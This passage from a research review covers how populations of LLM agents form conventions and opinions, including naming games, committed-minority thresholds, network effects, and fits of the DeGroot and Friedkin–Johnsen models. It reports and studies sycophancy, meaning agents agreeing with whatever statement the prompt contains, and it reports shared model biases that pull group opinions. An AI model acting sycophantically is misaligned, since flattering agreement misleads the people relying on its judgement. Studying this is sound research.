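Once a population has agreed on a letter for long enough, each agent's record contains only that letter. Ashery and colleagues started populations in this state and introduced agents committed to the other letter. The whole population adopted the committed agents' letter if their number exceeded a threshold, and otherwise stayed mixed.

The threshold varied enormously:

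- With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 2% was enough in one case, which is a single agent in a population of 48.
- With Llama-2-70b-Chat, the committed group had to be as large as 67%, which is no longer a minority.
- With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, populations that had agreed on the weak letter moved to the strong one without any committed agents.
- With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the thresholds lay between the two extremes.

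Overturning the strong letter always took more committed agents than overturning the weak one. In earlier laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

The models' thresholds are not strictly comparable. Llama-3 agents remembered three encounters while the others remembered five, and a shorter memory is easier to overwrite. For the other three models, Ashery and colleagues counted only changes completed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. Even so, a convention that arises spontaneously can be very fragile, and how fragile it is depends on both the model and the letter.

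### From two agents to ten thousand

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by the same group on how these preferences depend on the number of agents. It used eleven pairs of socially loaded words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen model QwQ-32B.

Running thousands of live agents would cost too much, so the researchers simulated them. With two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different records. The researchers stored each model's probability of choosing either word for every record, and the simulated agents choose words according to these probabilities. The results closely matched those of live agents in the cases where the researchers compared the two.

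Interaction changed the models' preferences in three ways:

- **Amplification.** Agents that slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than their individual preference would suggest.
- **Creation.** GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" but agreed more often on "African".
- **Reversal.** Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

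The direction also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference. Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, meaning a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

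Larger groups were more predictable. These are the results for GPT-4o with "White" and "African":

| Agents | Share of agreements on "African" |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The population size at which one word always won ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". An outcome that looks random in a test with 24 agents could therefore be certain in a larger deployment.

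Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, gives a formula for this change in a related game, where one agent speaks and only the listener learns. If a population starts evenly divided between two labels, the favoured one wins with probability

$$P \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Gamma}}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{Nh}{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $h$ is the strength of the speakers' preference, and $\alpha$ is how far one message moves a listener towards the label it hears. Random choices largely cancel out in a big group, but a shared preference does not. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, groups of eight sometimes agreed on "Dog" and sometimes on "Cat", while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

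With $h = 0.01$, an otherwise undecided speaker says the favoured label 50.25% of the time. If $\alpha = 0.1$, that label wins 69% of the time in groups of eight, 92% in groups of 24 and almost always in groups of 100. Ashery and colleagues could not have detected a preference this small even with 10,000 answers, because the random error in such a test is about half a percentage point. "Unbiased" agents may therefore have a bias large enough to determine which label the group adopts. Such a small bias does not explain the result for Llama-3.1, whose uneven response to mixed records is far larger and was measured directly.

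### Basins of attraction

Flint and colleagues also calculated what an infinitely large population would do. Their method, called mean-field theory, tracks the share of agents with each possible record and ignores chance differences between individuals. If $x_k$ is the share with record $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

The first term removes agents from record $k$, because each encounter updates their record. The second term adds the agents whose updated record is $k$. Here $x_i x_j$ is how often an agent with record $i$ meets one with record $j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the first agent has record $k$ afterward.

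The population is in a steady state when, for each possible record, as many agents switch to it as switch away from it. This happens when all agents' records contain only the strong word, or when all contain only the weak one. A steady state is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends in the same resting state, just as rain falling anywhere on one side of a ridge runs into the same valley. The trapped groups in the list experiments were in such a basin.

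In the naming game, every agent starts with an empty record, so every population starts from the same point. A very large population follows the path that the equation predicts and always settles on the same word. In a small population, a few chance matches early on can lead the agents to settle on the other word. Outcomes therefore become certain as populations grow, even when agreement on either word would be stable.

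For most combinations of model and word pair, consensus on the strong word was stable, while consensus on the weak word was either unstable or less likely to be reached from an empty start. With Llama and the pair "less" and "more", however, neither consensus was stable, so large populations kept using both words. A growing group can therefore become more predictable, but it can also lose its ability to agree.

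The calculation uses the same stored probabilities as the simulations and explains their results well, but it cannot show whether live agents would behave differently in a richer setting. As a partial check, Flint and colleagues let agents add short reasons for their choices. Preferences still arose in neutral agents and grew stronger with group size.

### Memory length and network shape

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks, where each could meet only three neighbours. Four of the networks were decentralised, with short routes between any two agents. The other four, which they call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer routes, so some agents served as bridges. The agents chose among ten letters to earn points and remembered their last two, five or ten encounters.

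Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 encounters. "Settled" in this table means that the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level:

| Network | Encounters remembered | Encounters until settled | Matches at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory made the decentralised networks settle more slowly and the centralised ones much faster. The centralised populations with long memories settled early without agreeing on one letter, because different clusters had each adopted their own. In both kinds of network, longer memory left more letters in use.

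Fictitious play may explain this. An agent whose last ten partners all chose M has to encounter Q six times before Q is the majority in its record. With a memory of two, it needs only two encounters. Long memory therefore helps a cluster keep its convention when its members meet outsiders, much as a small neighbourhood helped preserve silos in the flower experiment.

Bridge agents matched their partners less often than other agents in the same network, because their neighbours in different clusters used different letters. Agents whose neighbours also met each other matched more often. An experimenter who looked only at the match rate could see 89% success and miss that the population had no common convention.

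The main runs used only one model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then gave two other models 240 of the decisions it had faced. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as the original model in 95% of them, and GPT-4o-mini did in 94%. This suggests several models share the choice rule, though small differences could add up over a long run.

### Whether agreement needs a reward

Agents can settle on a shared name without being rewarded for agreeing. Tanaka gave GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents three meaningless five-letter labels and a memory of the last ten labels they had heard. The prompt offered no reward and did not ask for agreement, but groups still came to share a label. In runs that reached agreement, the number of messages needed grew roughly with the square of the group size.

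Tanaka explains that a convention can form because a speaker turns an uncertain preference into one definite label. If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, a group that started evenly undecided would stay that way. A spoken label is random at first, but the listener treats it as evidence and becomes more likely to say it later. Chance can then produce a convention without any reasoning about which label is better.

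The prompt still contains one hint of a shared task, the statement that "both players" are choosing a label for the same thing in repeated interactions. A model might infer from this that the labels should match. The letter experiment with full lists did not include this hint, and groups still agreed. Agreement therefore does not require a reward, but no one has yet compared otherwise identical populations with and without one to show how much it speeds agreement.

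Some of the agreement in reward-free games can come from the program that runs the game instead of the model. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, asked each listener whether to add a word to its list. If the model answered "yes", the program deleted every other word from both agents' lists. If it answered "no", the program added the word. The model never chose to give up its other words, so convergence here is weak evidence of its willingness to adopt a partner's choice. Even with these deletions, populations of Microsoft's phi3:14b at the lowest temperature had not agreed after 175,000 encounters, and their agents held over 30 words each on average.

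### Whose name wins in a mixed population

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used Tanaka's reward-free game to study populations that mix different models. A typical population had eight agents from each of three models in the same family, one large, one medium and one small. Each agent started the game with its memory filled with a meaningless label unique to its model. The label that all the agents eventually used showed which model had the most influence.

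In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two models and two labels, Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 39 of 48 runs, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in 32 of 48. When three models of similar size from different families competed, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, so there was no clear winner.

Large models did not simply refuse to change. Their agents also took up other labels at first, but they followed the majority in their memory more consistently. Minegishi and colleagues describe this with an assertion strength $w$. If label $k$ fills a share $m_k$ of an agent's memory, the agent says it with probability

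$$x_k = m_k\Big[1 + w\Big(m_k - \sum_l m_l^2\Big)\Big]$$

At $w = 0$, an agent whose memory is 60% one label says that label 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma 4 model ($w = 2.52$) says it 72% of the time, and the largest ($w = 3.44$) says it 77% of the time. An agent with a high $w$ keeps saying its starting label while that label is the majority in its memory, so other agents hear it more consistently.

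Longer memory generally helped the largest model's label win. In populations of 24 Gemma agents, that label won 42% of runs with a memory of six labels and 78% with a memory of 40. Population size had little effect on how often it won.

The explanation is less certain than the ranking. Minegishi and colleagues estimated $w$ from the same runs whose winners $w$ is meant to explain. A high $w$ also doesn't always favour a model's own label, because it makes an agent repeat another model's label once that label dominates the agent's memory. In the 7–9% of runs that the smallest model won, the larger models' agents helped spread its label.

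## Agents discussing contested topics over a network

Agents that discuss topics such as bitcoin or veganism write out arguments, whereas partners in a naming game offer only a label. Each agent also usually hears from only part of the group. If the agents averaged the opinions they heard, as in the DeGroot model, one could predict the group's final opinions and how fast it would reach them. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) checked both predictions against actual discussions.

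### Twenty agents and eight topics

Each discussion has 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, and lasts 80 rounds. The topics are bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, remote work, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, and "ghosting" (breaking off contact without explanation). Each agent's first prompt assigns it, with equal probability, to love the topic, hate it or be neutral about it. In every later round, the agent reads its own last message and those of its neighbours, then writes a new one.

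In most runs, a program draws the network at random, including each possible link with a probability between 15% and 35%, so an agent hears from roughly three to seven others. A few runs use a ring or a complete network, in which every agent hears from all the others.

The prompts also instruct agents described as stubborn to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion, and agents described as open-minded to give theirs 60%, with the rest split equally among their neighbours. Another model, GPT-5 nano, scores each message from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. Their published dataset contains 764 discussions and more than 1.2 million messages.

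### Where the group should end up, and how fast

Under DeGroot's rule, the group agrees on a weighted average of its starting opinions:

$$x_\infty = \sum_j \pi_j\,x_j(0), \qquad \pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i\,w_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \pi_j = 1$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s opinion, and $\pi_j$ is agent $j$'s centrality. An agent is more central when other agents, especially central ones, give its opinion a lot of weight, and when it gives its own opinion a lot of weight.

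In a two-agent example, a stubborn agent A and an open-minded agent B hear only each other. A weights its own opinion 0.8 and B's 0.2, while B weights its own 0.6 and A's 0.4. A's centrality is then two thirds and B's is one third. If A's opinion starts at 0 and B's at 1, they should converge to 0.33. Their opinions are 0.2 and 0.6 after one round, and 0.28 and 0.44 after two.

The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4 to 0.16. The factor 0.4 is $\lambda$, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of averaging multiplies a particular pattern of opinions. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to full agreement, which averaging leaves alone. Every other pattern shrinks, and $\lambda$ belongs to the one that shrinks most slowly. Disagreement should therefore halve in about

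$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda|}$$

rounds. This is 3.1 rounds for $\lambda = 0.8$ and 6.6 rounds for $\lambda = 0.9$.

Sparse networks and stubborn agents both raise $\lambda$. If all 20 agents gave their own opinions a weight of 0.6, a complete network would have a $\lambda$ of 0.58, and disagreement would halve in 1.3 rounds. In a ring where each agent hears only its two neighbours, $\lambda$ would be 0.98 and halving would take 35 rounds, because an opinion takes ten rounds to reach the other side.

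### The right speed and the wrong destination

Across 110 discussions with different networks and self-weights, the average halving times were close to the predicted curve, and networks with more links converged faster.

The groups also came close to consensus. In the bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the agents' scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Over all 315 discussions with stated weights, it ended at 0.083 on average, which is half a step on the scorer's seven-point scale. Pure averaging would have narrowed the spread further. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a starting spread of 0.4 should be below 0.001 after 60 rounds. The halving time covers only the early fall in spread from 0.4 to 0.2, so the match does little to explain why the decline later levels off.

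DeGroot's formula failed to predict the final opinions. When Yazici and colleagues sorted these into for, neutral and against, the formula gave the right category 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With only for and against, it was right 60% of the time. Its typical error was 0.32, nearly a third of the whole scale.

These figures alone are a weak test of DeGroot's formula, because a weighted average of 20 random starting opinions is usually within about 0.1 of neutral, so the formula makes nearly the same prediction every time. An error of 0.32 mostly shows that groups tended to finish well to one side of neutral. Runs with a lopsided start are a stronger test, because the formula then predicts that the initial majority will prevail.

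Yazici and colleagues ran 150 discussions of bitcoin and veganism among networked agents, with a large majority for or against at the start. Groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the groups leaned towards approval. Yazici and colleagues suggest that these leanings come from the model's training. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* reports something similar for pairs of agents, whose opinions typically moved towards a point specific to the topic, usually within the first round.

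### How a weak shared pull can decide the outcome

It may seem odd that one formula from a model works and the other fails. A shared anchor, like the one that drew three agents towards 0.8 in an earlier example, can produce both results even if its pull is weak. Suppose that in each round every agent averages as before but gives 3% of the weight to a fixed opinion $b$ that all agents share:

$$x_i(t+1) = 0.97\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + 0.03\,b$$

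Each round multiplies the influence of the starting opinions by 0.97, so only 9% of it remains after 80 rounds, and the group ends up near $b$ almost wherever it began. Each round also multiplies the differences between agents by $0.97\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. This shortens their halving time only from 3.1 to 2.7 rounds for $\lambda = 0.8$, and from 6.6 to 5.1 for $\lambda = 0.9$. Differences this small could easily go unnoticed in a plot of halving times.

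On this account, the agents converge on the opinion they all lean towards, and the network determines how quickly. Yazici and colleagues did not fit such a rule to their data, so the 3% is only an illustration. If that figure is roughly right, the agents influence one another, but this has little effect on their final opinion after a long discussion.

### Telling agents how much to trust themselves

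In 108 further discussions, the prompts still described agents as stubborn or open-minded but gave no numerical weights. These groups ended with a spread of 0.165, twice that of the groups with stated weights, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

DeGroot's rule does not obviously explain this. In a connected network, any positive weight on the neighbours eventually leads to full agreement, and 80 rounds is a long time. An agent told only that it is stubborn may give its neighbours no weight, while "0.20" is an instruction to move a little every time. Whatever the cause, some of the close fit to DeGroot's speed may come from prompts that told the agents to behave like DeGroot's agents. The fit therefore does not establish how fast agents would converge if they chose their own weights.

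### Which mechanisms a model needs

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, estimated the shared pull directly. They had groups of 30 agents, run on three small open models, discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. Each agent read up to ten random posts by its neighbours, wrote a short private justification and then posted. An embedding model trained to tell opposite stances apart scored each post from −1 to 1.

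Their fullest model combines five ingredients. Leaving out the fifth, an extra weight for like-minded neighbours, it reads

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\,x_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\,\bar{x}_i(t) + \lambda_0\,x_i(0) + \lambda_b\,b$$

where $\bar{x}_i(t)$ is the average opinion of the agent's neighbours, $b$ is an opinion shared by all agents, and the four weights add up to 1. Setting $\lambda_b$ to zero gives a Friedkin–Johnsen model, and setting $\lambda_0$ to zero as well gives DeGroot. The researchers fitted eight such models to 24 discussions for each combination of language model and topic, then predicted eight new discussions.

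The shared opinion made by far the largest difference. The table shows the range over the three topics, with weights from the fullest model. The last column compares the errors of Friedkin–Johnsen models with and without the shared opinion when predicting the group's average.

| Language model | Weight on neighbours | Weight on the shared opinion | Error removed by the shared opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
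| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.004–0.04 | 0.26–0.31 | 81–88% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.05–0.17 | 0.20–0.27 | 56–66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02–0.16 | 0.17–0.37 | 14–85% |

With the Llama weights for climate change, an agent that starts at −1 and is still there moves next to −0.48 if all its neighbours are at −1, and to −0.45 if they are all at 1. The shared opinion causes nearly all of this change, and the neighbours hardly matter. With the Gemma weights for gun control, the same agent moves to −0.76 or −0.43 respectively, so its neighbours make a real difference.

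Anchoring to the starting opinion added almost nothing, with a weight of at most 0.04. This is surprising because the prompt reminded agents of their assigned stance before every post and described it as stable. Extra weight for like-minded neighbours cut the error by at most 15% in models without a shared opinion, and barely changed it in models that had one. On two fixed networks, estimating a separate weight for every link improved predictions for new discussions little or not at all.

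A model that ignores neighbours, in which each agent drifts from its starting opinion towards $b$, did about as well as the full model and sometimes slightly better. One could therefore predict the average opinion of many of these groups without knowing who talked to whom. Agents may still influence each other, since most fitted weights on neighbours were clearly above zero.

### Where the fits fail

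None of the eight opinion models predicted the spread of opinions well. Adding the shared opinion to a Friedkin–Johnsen model increased the error in the variance by between 6% and 21% in all nine combinations of language model and topic. A likely reason is that these opinion models pull every agent steadily towards the same point, while random word choices and imperfect scoring keep actual posts varying. The spread shows whether a group reaches consensus or stays divided, so the models are weakest at predicting that outcome.

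The fitted pull may also come partly from the measurement. Until an agent posts, Probine and colleagues measure its opinion by scoring the prompt that assigned its stance. If the agent's posts then score closer to the middle than its prompt did, the fit will count this as a move towards the shared opinion, although the agent has not changed its mind. The researchers compared the scores for 100 climate posts with their own ratings and found a moderate correlation. The scores were noisier for posts that doubted human-caused climate change, where such a false move would be most likely. Probine and colleagues accept that $b$ may reflect the prompts and the scoring as well as the model's leaning.

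He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that the plain DeGroot model can describe agents almost perfectly. They asked a question on which a language model should have no view, "What kind of person is Noah?", and gave five agents different stances, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The agents all ran on the same language model and talked for 20 rounds. The DeGroot fit had a total squared error of 0.009 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 for Mistral Large, the worst fit among the five models tested.

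The absence of a default stance may be part of the explanation, but the two tests also differ in how easily the DeGroot model could fail. Yazici et al. fixed the weights before the discussion, so the model predicted a specific end point. He et al. estimated the weights afterwards from the same discussion. When starting opinions span the whole scale, some set of weights can produce a consensus almost anywhere on it. If all five agents had drifted towards a positive view because the language model leans that way, the fit could have reproduced the drift by giving more weight to the positive agents. Once the agents agree, every set of weights predicts no further change, so the later rounds provide little evidence about which weights are right.

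Their mixed group, with one agent from each of the five models, shows how uncertain such weights are. In the DeGroot fit, DeepSeek's agent gives Qwen's opinion a weight of 0.76. That weight is zero in the Friedkin–Johnsen fit, which comes from a separate run whose prompts also included each agent's first opinion. He and colleagues warn that the results depend on the single set of starting stances they used.

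### Accepting and rejecting arguments

The fits describe a drift towards one opinion but not the exchanges that produce it. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues have 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. They record whether the listener accepts, rejects or ignores the speaker's argument in each exchange, and update the listener's score by the same one-step rule that Cau, Failla and Rossetti use.

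In half the settings, the agents debated the statement that the ship is the same, and in the other half, the statement that it is completely different. Mistral 7B agents came to agree with whichever statement they were given. Llama 3 8B agents agreed that the ship is the same, but when the statement said it was different, most mildly disagreed by the end. The starting distribution of opinions had little lasting effect, as in the bitcoin and veganism discussions.

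In a first version of the study, posted in February 2025, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) attributed this agreement to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with whoever they are talking to. In the journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) reject that explanation. A sycophantic agent would accept arguments from either side equally often. Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from a partner who agreed with the statement more than they did, but as few as 20% from a partner who agreed with it less. Llama agents showed the same bias, but less strongly.

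This asymmetry is enough to move a whole group. Suppose two agents disagree and each is equally likely to be the listener. As listener, the lower-scoring agent moves up with probability 0.6 and the higher-scoring agent moves down with probability 0.2, so an encounter raises their combined score by $0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ steps on average. Rejections add to the upward drift because agents reject the less favourable arguments more often, and the program then moves the agents further up.

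A second piece of evidence against flattery is less convincing than the acceptance rates. In simple simulations without a language model, agents that always accepted ended up strongly disagreeing with the statement, and agents that always rejected ended up strongly agreeing. Neither rule should favour one end of the scale if the starting opinions are balanced. A quirk in the program could explain the results. If it counts "accept" as a step down and "reject" as a step up when two agents with equal opinions meet, these outcomes follow. The later study by Cau, Failla and Rossetti leaves such pairs unchanged.

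Even those rates rule out only flattery of the partner. Mistral agents agreed with the prompt whether it stated that the ship was the same or that it was different, so they are unlikely to have had a settled view on the question. They seem to have favoured agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contained, which one could reasonably call sycophancy towards the prompt.

Cau, Pansanella and colleagues also used a classifier, which marked about a fifth of the arguments as fallacious, most often because the reasons were irrelevant to the conclusion. Listeners changed their opinion after 54–79% of the fallacious arguments, depending on the setting. These percentages alone do not show that the fallacies were persuasive, since listeners might have changed their opinion just as often after sound arguments.

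### One model, two ways of recording an opinion

The asymmetry does not hold for every model. Cau, Failla and Rossetti ran the ship debate on networks of 100 agents, half strongly for the statement and half strongly against. Llama 3.2 3B agents drifted towards agreement wherever the two sides had contact. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed their opinions in 100 rounds on any network. They began to shift only when the prompt also included the distribution of opinions among the listener's neighbours, and then mainly when most neighbours were on the speaker's side.

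Probine and colleagues used the same Gemma model, and their agents drifted towards a shared opinion on all three topics. The two studies differ in their topics, but also in how they record opinions. One program checks for the word "accept" or "reject", while the other scores free text, in which an agent can soften its tone without conceding anything.

In an early experiment, Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, had 18 agents decide how much funding an item should get. The agents began in favour of full, partial or no funding and met in random pairs 90 times. The experiment varied only how agents gave their new opinion after each meeting: they either wrote it freely or chose one of the three options.

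When agents answered by multiple choice, the groups nearly always agreed on partial funding, the only compromise on the list. Cisneros-Velarde tested 63 combinations of item, reasons and mixed starting opinions, with 20 simulations of each. In 83% of the combinations for Llama 3 70B and 97% for Mistral 7B, all 20 simulations ended with every agent supporting partial funding.

Opinions remained more varied when agents could answer freely. When half the Llama agents began in favour of full funding for a neutral item and half in favour of none, 82% ended up supporting partial funding, 16% none and 3% full. Agents often proposed a midpoint between their own figure and their partner's, but those who had settled on zero tended to stay there. With the same starting split, 97% of Mistral agents ended up in favour of no funding. That figure is misleading because most of them had not named an amount,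 which Cisneros-Velarde counts as no funding.

The answer format also affected whether agents raised ethical objections. When asked about funding "destructive bombs" in free answers, Llama agents objected on moral grounds, and groups that began with 16 of 18 members in favour of full funding ended with an average of 83% in favour of none. With multiple choice, the groups settled on partial funding for the bombs too. Even with free answers, agents that all began in favour of full funding did not always change their view, because two agents who already agreed often saw no reason to reconsider. In that case, 77% of Mistral agents and 6% of Llama agents still favoured full funding at the end.

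Cisneros-Velarde then let agents see the opinions they had formed after their previous two meetings. In free answers, agents referred to those opinions and changed their views less abruptly. With multiple choice, the share of combinations that always ended in agreement on partial funding fell to 67% for Llama and 73% for Mistral.

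## Telling influence apart from a shared starting bias

When two agents running on the same model argue about vaccination and both end in favour, the one who opposed it may have been persuaded, or may have returned to the model's default stance. The fits in the previous section suggest that the default stance often matters more than the neighbours, but a formula fitted to discussions cannot show what the agents would have done without a discussion.

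The most direct test is to run the agents alone. Each agent keeps its prompt and its memory of its own answers, and it answers the same questions as many times as in an ordinary run, but it never sees what the others wrote. Comparing the two runs shows the effect of the discussion.

### The same agents with and without a discussion

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) ran this control on current models in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*. Ten agents discuss whether governments should subsidise electric cars. In each of 20 rounds, every agent reads all the statements from the round before, writes its own, and then rates six claims, three for subsidies and three against. A program turns the ratings into one opinion score between −1 and 1. An agent that agreed equally with all six would score 0, so a general tendency to agree is not counted as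 an opinion.

Each agent has a persona, a one-sentence description of who it is. Some groups had mild personas, such as a rural mechanic with doubts about cost, and others had committed ones, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity. The table gives the final standard deviation of the opinions, which started at 0.47 in the mild groups.

| Model | Mild, alone | Mild, discussing | Committed, alone | Committed, discussing |
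| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The agents in the mild Claude Opus 5 group ended just as close together without reading each other's messages as they did after discussion, so a researcher who ran only the discussions might wrongly credit their arguments for the convergence. With GPT-4.1, running only the discussions would understate the influence. The spread fell from 0.47 to 0.34 when the agents talked but rose to 0.60 when they were on their own. Discussion therefore made a difference of 0.26, twice the 0.13 drop seen in the discussions alone.

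No agent with a committed persona changed sides when alone on any of these models. After a discussion, 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents and 90% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents were still on their assigned side. The default stance therefore explains the agreement among Opus agents with mild personas, but much of the agreement among committed ones comes from discussion.

Each figure comes from three to five runs. Agents in the control neither read others' statements nor write their own, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of reading and writing, a limitation that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might argue itself into a different opinion while writing.

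### Agents that drift from a view they share

Another way to remove the pressure to change is to pair agents that already agree. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, gave two agents the same strong view, liberal or conservative, on one of eight US political topics such as gun control, and had them exchange 20 messages. If agents change their opinions only because of what others say, these agents should have kept theirs. The experiment covered nine models, mostly from 2024, with 50 conversations for nearly every combination of model, topic and side.

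Conservative pairs often drifted to liberal positions, and the reverse was much rarer. When agents running on a Mixtral model discussed climate change, 92% of the conservative conversations contained a liberal message, and none of the liberal conversations contained a conservative one. The drift was about as common in groups of five and ten as it was in pairs.

Most of the models had shown no such drift in a simpler test, where an agent with an assigned view answered a multiple-choice question. Questioning single agents can miss a bias, as in the naming game of Flint and colleagues.

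Sycophancy does not explain how the drift begins, because the first agent to change its view moved away from an opinion that its partner still held. In many settings the partner did not change its view, but sycophancy could explain why it sometimes followed.

The frequency of the drift is less certain than its direction. A conversation counts as drifting if even one message is rated as being on the other side. If the rating model misclassified 2% of messages at random, about a third of all 20-message conversations would count. Random errors could not produce drift in 92% of the liberal conversations and none on the other side, but a second rating model found drift in only 30% of the same liberal conversations. The program also rewrites an agent's prompt to match the latest rating, so a rating error can cause a real change of opinion. Because no agent wrote its messages alone, the experiment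 doesn't show whether the drift requires a partner.

### Four pulls on one opinion

*Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, by Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, estimates influence and bias together. Two agents exchange arguments for five rounds about one of 12 statements, which range from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent starts with one of five opinions from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and every pairing of starting opinions gets 25 discussions. After each round, a program prompts both agents to report how far they agree with the statement, then removes the question from their memory so that it does not affect the rest of the discussion.

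The model of the discussion adds up four pulls on agent $i$, whose partner is agent $j$:

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta_{\text{topic}}\,(b - x_i) + \beta_{\text{agree}}\,(2 - x_i) + \beta_{\text{anchor}}\,(a - x_i)$$

- The interaction, with strength $\alpha$, pulls the agent towards its partner.
- The topic bias pulls it towards $b$, a point that the fit estimates for each topic.
- The agreement bias pulls it towards "strongly agree", whatever the statement is.
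- The anchoring bias pulls it towards $a$, the first opinion of the agent that opened the discussion. It affects only the other agent.

The variety of starting pairs makes it possible to separate a partner's influence from a bias. When an agent and its partner both start at −2, the partner exerts no pull, so any movement by the agent must come from a bias. When the partner starts at 2 instead, both the partner and the bias act on the agent.

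Testing both a statement and its negation separates the topic bias from the agreement bias. An agent with a firm view should give opposite answers to "vaccinations are necessary for public health" and "vaccinations are not necessary for public health". Suppose agents settle at 1.5 on a statement and at −0.5 on its negation. Half the difference (1) reflects a view of the topic, and the average (0.5) reflects a habit of agreeing.

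The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of possible values for each strength and uses the data to narrow it. It also lets every pull fade over time by a factor $e^{-t/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, for example, a pull has 14% of its original strength by the third exchange. The fitted pulls faded quickly, so a longer dialogue between two agents adds little.

In all six models, the topic bias alone predicted the changes better than any other single pull. Agents settled near the scientific consensus on questions that have one, and nearer to neutral on matters of taste. The interaction was the second-best predictor for most models. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable, it tended to be at least as strong as the topic bias. But these agents also moved least, and their biases were small, which makes the partner's relative influence look large. The Grok agents ended about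 as far apart as they began.

The agreement bias varied most across models. It was about as strong as the other effects in Llama 3.1 8B, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and negative in Qwen2.5 7B, whose agents leaned towards disagreeing.

A fitted pull towards $b$ does not prove that training caused it. To test this, Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. The points towards which agents drifted shifted with the level of agreement they were trained on, but only agents trained on strong disagreement drifted towards a point on the disagreeing side. This is much stronger evidence than the fit because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the effect changed too, though it covers only one model and one topic. The retrained agents also seemed to respond more to their partners, but that difference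 is uncertain.

### Moving the group's starting point

Researchers often can't retrain a model, but they can always change the opinions a group starts with. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) uses such changes to test for influence. If agents average one another's opinions, a group that starts higher should finish higher, whereas agents that return to a default stance should finish in the same place wherever they start.

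The test assumes a familiar rule, the Friedkin–Johnsen model with a shared anchor:

$$x_i(t+1) = \gamma \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\gamma-\eta)\,x_i(0) + \eta\,p$$

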